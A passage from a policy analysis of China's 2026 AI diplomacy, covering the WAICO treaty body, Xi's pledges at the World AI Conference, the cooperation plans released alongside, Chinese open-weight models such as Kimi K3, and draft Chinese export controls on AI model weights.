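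These critics say less about what members want. China says WAICO responds to what Xi calls "the call of the Global South", and the demand is real even if the phrase flatters China. Many of these countries cannot train advanced models themselves, and American supply has become less predictable. In June 2026 Washington briefly limited foreigners' use of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the controls once more safeguards were in place, but a government that had built services on those models would have faced a few days of disruption. Blablová notes that China may seem the more stable partner by comparison.

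Vaknin, however, advises Israel not to join, because membership could cause friction with Washington and complicate Israel's place in Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership. He contrasts this with 2015, when Israel joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, another institution China proposed. The bank had 57 founding members, including Britain, France and Germany, despite American objections. WAICO has 38 members, and those three countries are not among them. The bank had capital to lend, and rivalry between China and the United States was milder then, so WAICO's lower number does not necessarily mean that China has become less persuasive.

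### Why a treaty body is different, and how to judge it

China could write the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan as it liked, and could quietly drop either one. That will be harder with WAICO. Once the treaty is in force, WAICO should have a Council that meets, staff to pay, and members who can complain if the promised training doesn't arrive. Positions the Council adopts will be those of a group of governments rather than China alone, but China will have to persuade the other members before it can speak in WAICO's name.

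None of this guarantees that the organisation will do more than hold meetings and produce reports that few people read. India's World suggests judging WAICO by whether it has steady funding, whether its work shapes national AI strategies, and whether countries treat it as truly multilateral.

The last of these is the hardest to measure, but a few events would provide evidence. If the Council appointed a Secretariat head from Brazil or Kenya, or adopted something that China had opposed, it would be hard to call WAICO a Chinese instrument. If India or Thailand joined, or a Western government asked for observer status, it would show that countries on good terms with Washington saw a use for WAICO. A budget that came almost entirely from Beijing would suggest that WAICO is a Chinese instrument.

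The first test of Caster's and Blablová's shared prediction at the UN will come early, in May 2027, when governments meet in New York for the second Global Dialogue and the review of the UN's two AI bodies. WAICO's 38 founders make up about a fifth of the UN's members, too few to carry a vote alone but enough to change a draft if they act together. Brazil, South Africa and Kenya have independent foreign policies and may not follow China's lead. Caster's warning will look much stronger if they argue for China's wording on sovereignty in New York after a year in WAICO.

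## The training, regional centres and open models China offers

Near the end of the keynote, Xi made three promises to developing countries for the next five years. China would provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes, develop AI application centres with six regional groupings, and help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese AI weather-warning system. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cut much of the speech from its summary but kept all three promises and their figures. They are firmer than most of what China had offered other countries on AI since 2023, but small compared with the models that Chinese companies give away, which Xi covered in a few words about open source.

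### Three pledges

Xi did not say whether the training would happen at the centres.

The training pledge works out at 1,000 places a year. The Group of 77, the main UN caucus of developing countries, has 134 members, so an even split would give each seven or eight places a year. If China kept every place for the 28 other countries that signed the WAICO treaty on the eve of the speech, each would get about 36. Xi did not say how long the courses would last, so a three-day seminar may count the same as a year of study. Seven trained officials a year could matter a good deal to a ministry in Lesotho but would make little difference in larger countries such as Ethiopia or Indonesia.

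Even so, this looks like more training than China offered in the 2024 Capacity Plan, in which it promised ten workshops by the end of 2025 but didn't say how many people would attend. An early workshop drew people from nearly 40 countries. If each of the ten had about 40 participants, which is only a guess, China would have trained some 400 people in 15 months, a pace about a third of the new annual rate.

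The six partners for the centres are BRICS, the SCO, the African Union, the Arab League, the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN and the Latin American and Caribbean bloc CELAC. Their memberships overlap (Egypt belongs to three of them), but together they include more than 100 countries. The centres could reach governments that have stayed out of WAICO, such as India, Nigeria and Egypt.

The pledge on regional centres is the hardest to check, because Xi gave no locations, staff numbers or opening dates. China also already had AI cooperation centres with BRICS and with Laos, an ASEAN member, and "develop" in the English text could mean enlarging an existing one. The word "application" suggests that the centres will help people use AI rather than do basic research.

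MAZU is the easiest offer to check because it has a target of 30 countries. China had launched the system at WAIC a year earlier, and Xi did not say whether the 30 would include countries that had already tried it. *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, named MAZU at the 2026 conference as the kind of project that deserves priority because it can produce results soon. Few governments would object to better storm warnings, but a forecast saves lives only if somebody passes it on in time, so much will depend on whether China also helps with weather stations and local alert systems.

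Xi attached no budget to any of the three.

### Four documents released the same day

The planning commission and other departments published the 2026 Cooperation Plan on the day of the speech. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists the plan's eight initiatives, most of which closely resemble one of the 13 points from 2025.

| 2026 Cooperation Plan | 2025 Action Plan | What changed |
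|---|---|---|
| High-quality data | Shared datasets, possibly a global platform | Little |
| Inclusive access to computing power | Data centres and common standards for computing power | More emphasis on access |
| Sharing open-source ecosystems | Cross-border open-source communities | Little |
| AI across sectors | AI in industry and public services | Now under the AI Plus label |
| Digital talent | Training, as part of capacity building | A heading of its own |
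| Rules and standards | Dialogue among national standards bodies | Mechanisms to coordinate standards |
| Safety governance | Testing, shared threat information, emergency response | Open platforms for sharing good practice |
| AI for good | Capacity building for developing countries | Cooperation on research governance and scientific "public goods" for the Global South |

None of the eight headings is about energy use or the UN's two AI bodies, both of which the 2025 plan covered. The additions are mostly practical, such as the international platforms for industrial cooperation and support for AI agents mentioned in Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026).

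Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) notes that the plan never names WAICO, but describes the plan as "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". The plan does overlap with WAICO's priorities, but Chinese departments wrote it on their own, and WAICO's Council, where other governments will have a say, had not yet met.

The promise to provide computing power to other countries will be the hardest to keep, because China is short of advanced chips itself. Chinese practitioners at WAIC described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the leading international ones, and China's frontier laboratories still train largely on Nvidia hardware they access through partners abroad, as Graylin and colleagues report.

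The second document, from the cyberspace regulator, concerns AI agents, which none of the 13 points of 2025 covered. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* describes a non-binding proposal that agents from different companies and countries should be able to work together, which requires common ways to identify themselves, connect and exchange messages. The regulator also wanted shared infrastructure that does not tie users to one company, clearer rules for sending data across borders, and technical, financial and training support for developing countries.

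This is the most original of the four texts. Agents are spreading quickly, and there are no settled rules for when an agent from one country makes a booking or a payment through an agent from another. Samm Sacks wrote in DigiChina's forum that speakers at WAIC debated whether agents should have legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers for life. Early proposals on such questions can shape the eventual standard. An identification system would make agents easier to trace after an accident and easier for a government to monitor. The initiative has a section on "respecting diverse governance models", which suggests that each government would decide how to use that ability.

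The industry ministry guided the third text, an action plan on the international governance of AI ethics. The plan makes risk tiers a priority again, after China's weaker wording in 2025, along with oversight throughout a system's life. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* also mentions research on explainability, privacy and bias, and safeguards for children, older people and people with disabilities. One provision, which applies only to China, would add AI ethics to the national education system. Such a domestic measure is unusual in a text addressed to the world, and Chinese officials can carry it out on their own.

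The fourth document is the chair's statement, which contains fifteen propositions by Yao's count. *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (Xinhua, 2026) calls for a "new model of token economy" built on language models and led by agents. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes, and AI companies usually charge by the token. China did not define "token economy". The term presumably means an economy in which businesses buy work from AI agents and pay by the token, which would suit Chinese companies that sell tokens cheaply abroad. The statement also calls for countries to create property rights in data sooner, and describes innovation as "enterprise-led" and "market-driven".

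### Kimi K3 and the open-weight offer

Open-weight models are the largest part of what China offers because anybody with a suitable computer can download them, whereas a training programme reaches only the people who get a place on it. Private companies, however, make most of these models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, more than for any other model family. Luong describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users.

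Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 just before WAIC opened. DigiChina's editors call the timing "seemingly coordinated". It may have been, but Moonshot also had a commercial reason to launch that week, when the world's technology press was in Shanghai. Sacks found the company's booth rather bare, with staff offering free tokens to visitors who followed it on social media. The modest display gives some reason to doubt that officials had planned Kimi K3 as the showpiece of Xi's speech.

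Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that open models make Chinese technology part of daily work around the world, improve the country's image and may bring customers to its cloud services. Start-ups that release them win attention from investors and engineers. Because these companies lack the chips to serve every user while training the next model, they also benefit when users run the model on their own machines. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that developers abroad improve the models for free, which partly makes up for the American chip controls.

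A free model can still be expensive to run. Moonshot AI released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the autumn, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model in the "3T" class, meaning about three trillion parameters. Webster notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A university in Zambia can run a small Qwen model on its own computers, but it would probably have to pay a cloud company to use the best Chinese models.

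The developers' finances are another weakness. The economist Alicia García Herrero argues that open weights leave little profit, and BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, finds that Chinese AI companies earn little because the strategy relies on future revenue. Graylin reports that chatbots and other text services make hardly any money inside China, and that the laboratories earn a growing share of their income abroad. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model. Alibaba has kept some of its models closed, which people at other companies described to Graylin as a business decision.

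So the offer depends on companies that may eventually need to charge for their best models, or on a state willing to cover their losses. Xi promised neither subsidies nor future releases. Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against security. Kristy Loke, in Graylin and colleagues' collection, thinks openness is a long-term commitment that extends beyond model weights, because China also wants to share know-how and infrastructure. Both could be right, but foreign developers who have built products on Chinese weights care mainly about whether the next version will be available.

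### Limits on model weights

In July, the month of the keynote, news organisations reported that Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's AI models. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, the commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign downloads of model weights. Foreign customers could still have used the models as an online service.

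Laboratory leaders told Graylin at WAIC that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models. He thought this could be because the laboratories did not know about the plan, because officials disagreed about it, or because the limits would be narrower than a general move to closed weights.

The draft that the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October fits the third explanation best. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of export controls, including some methods for training large models, agent systems and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover models that contain restricted technology and run on computers abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. They would exempt technology that is already public, and companies exporting open-source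 technology would get simplified licensing.

China would ban some exports outright. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, central government work or critical infrastructure. These categories are narrow, and probably no government would give such systems away.

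The exemption for public technology covers Kimi K3, whose weights are already public, but it doesn't cover a new model until the developer releases it. The government can therefore intervene just before a release, when control is most useful to it. From 16 October, companies also had to register certain transfers abroad, although the ministries had not yet settled the final rules.

Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), which cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covered some models it had not yet released. A start-up founder told the same outlet that smaller companies used to guess at the rules and hold back, but now had an example to follow.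 In early November, Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December. For now, Chinese companies still release their best weights, but some transfers need registration and stricter rules may follow. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was not shutting off the supply but was "making clear that it can".

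Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would be enough to lead it to do so, because people in China communicate on platforms that check their identity and monitor what they write. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets are a more likely reason, though a British and American assessment in July had found the best Chinese models well behind in offensive hacking. The commerce ministry's explanation in October supports his view, since it mentioned AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself.

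That concern is serious, but it is also a national security argument for restricting AI exports. It came three months after Xi asked countries not to overstretch such arguments. China can fairly answer that its draft leaves most AI technology free to export, though American officials say much the same about their chip controls.

### Delivery and dependence

Since July, Chinese companies have delivered more than the government has, releasing new model weights and, in DeepSeek's case, some of the software it uses to run its models. There is little public evidence yet on the training places, the six centres or new users of MAZU. The planning commission published its ten case studies of cooperation on the day of the speech, so they describe earlier projects, and officials chose them to show success. Only five months of the five-year programme have passed, but by the summer of 2027 China should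 be able to name about 1,000 people who have taken a course.

If China does deliver, critics expect its standards to come with the help. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes the popularity of Chinese open models as a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and WAICO as a way to steer developing countries towards it. This would not require pressure. Officials would learn on Chinese tools, a regional centre would build its first projects with them, and local companies would write software that fits them. After a few years, switching suppliers would cost more than staying, and the testing methods and agent protocols that came with the tools would become the local standard, even without a vote in parliament.

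Graylin thinks critics are right about China's intentions, while China's defenders are right that the help matches what developing countries want from the UN. He advises Western governments to take part as observers and to work on testing standards, which seems more useful than a boycott that would leave the subject to China. It would also help if developing countries pooled what they had learned from building data centres, as Gill suggested at WAIC, so that others could compare budgets, technical designs and suppliers before signing a contract.

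The risk of dependence also varies across the offer. It is low for a seminar, and fairly low for downloaded weights, because the user can modify them, run them on any suitable hardware and keep them if relations with Beijing worsen. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues warn in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that wide adoption of Chinese open models may still change whom countries rely on, and urge policymakers to study how people actually use them. The risk is much higher for a model that runs on a Chinese company's servers, since the company can suddenly change the price, the content rules or the terms of access. The October draft would not affect such access but would add controls on the export of models. If the final rules make new weights harder to release, foreign users will have to rely more on Chinese servers, and the offer will be worth less to governments that want AI of their own.
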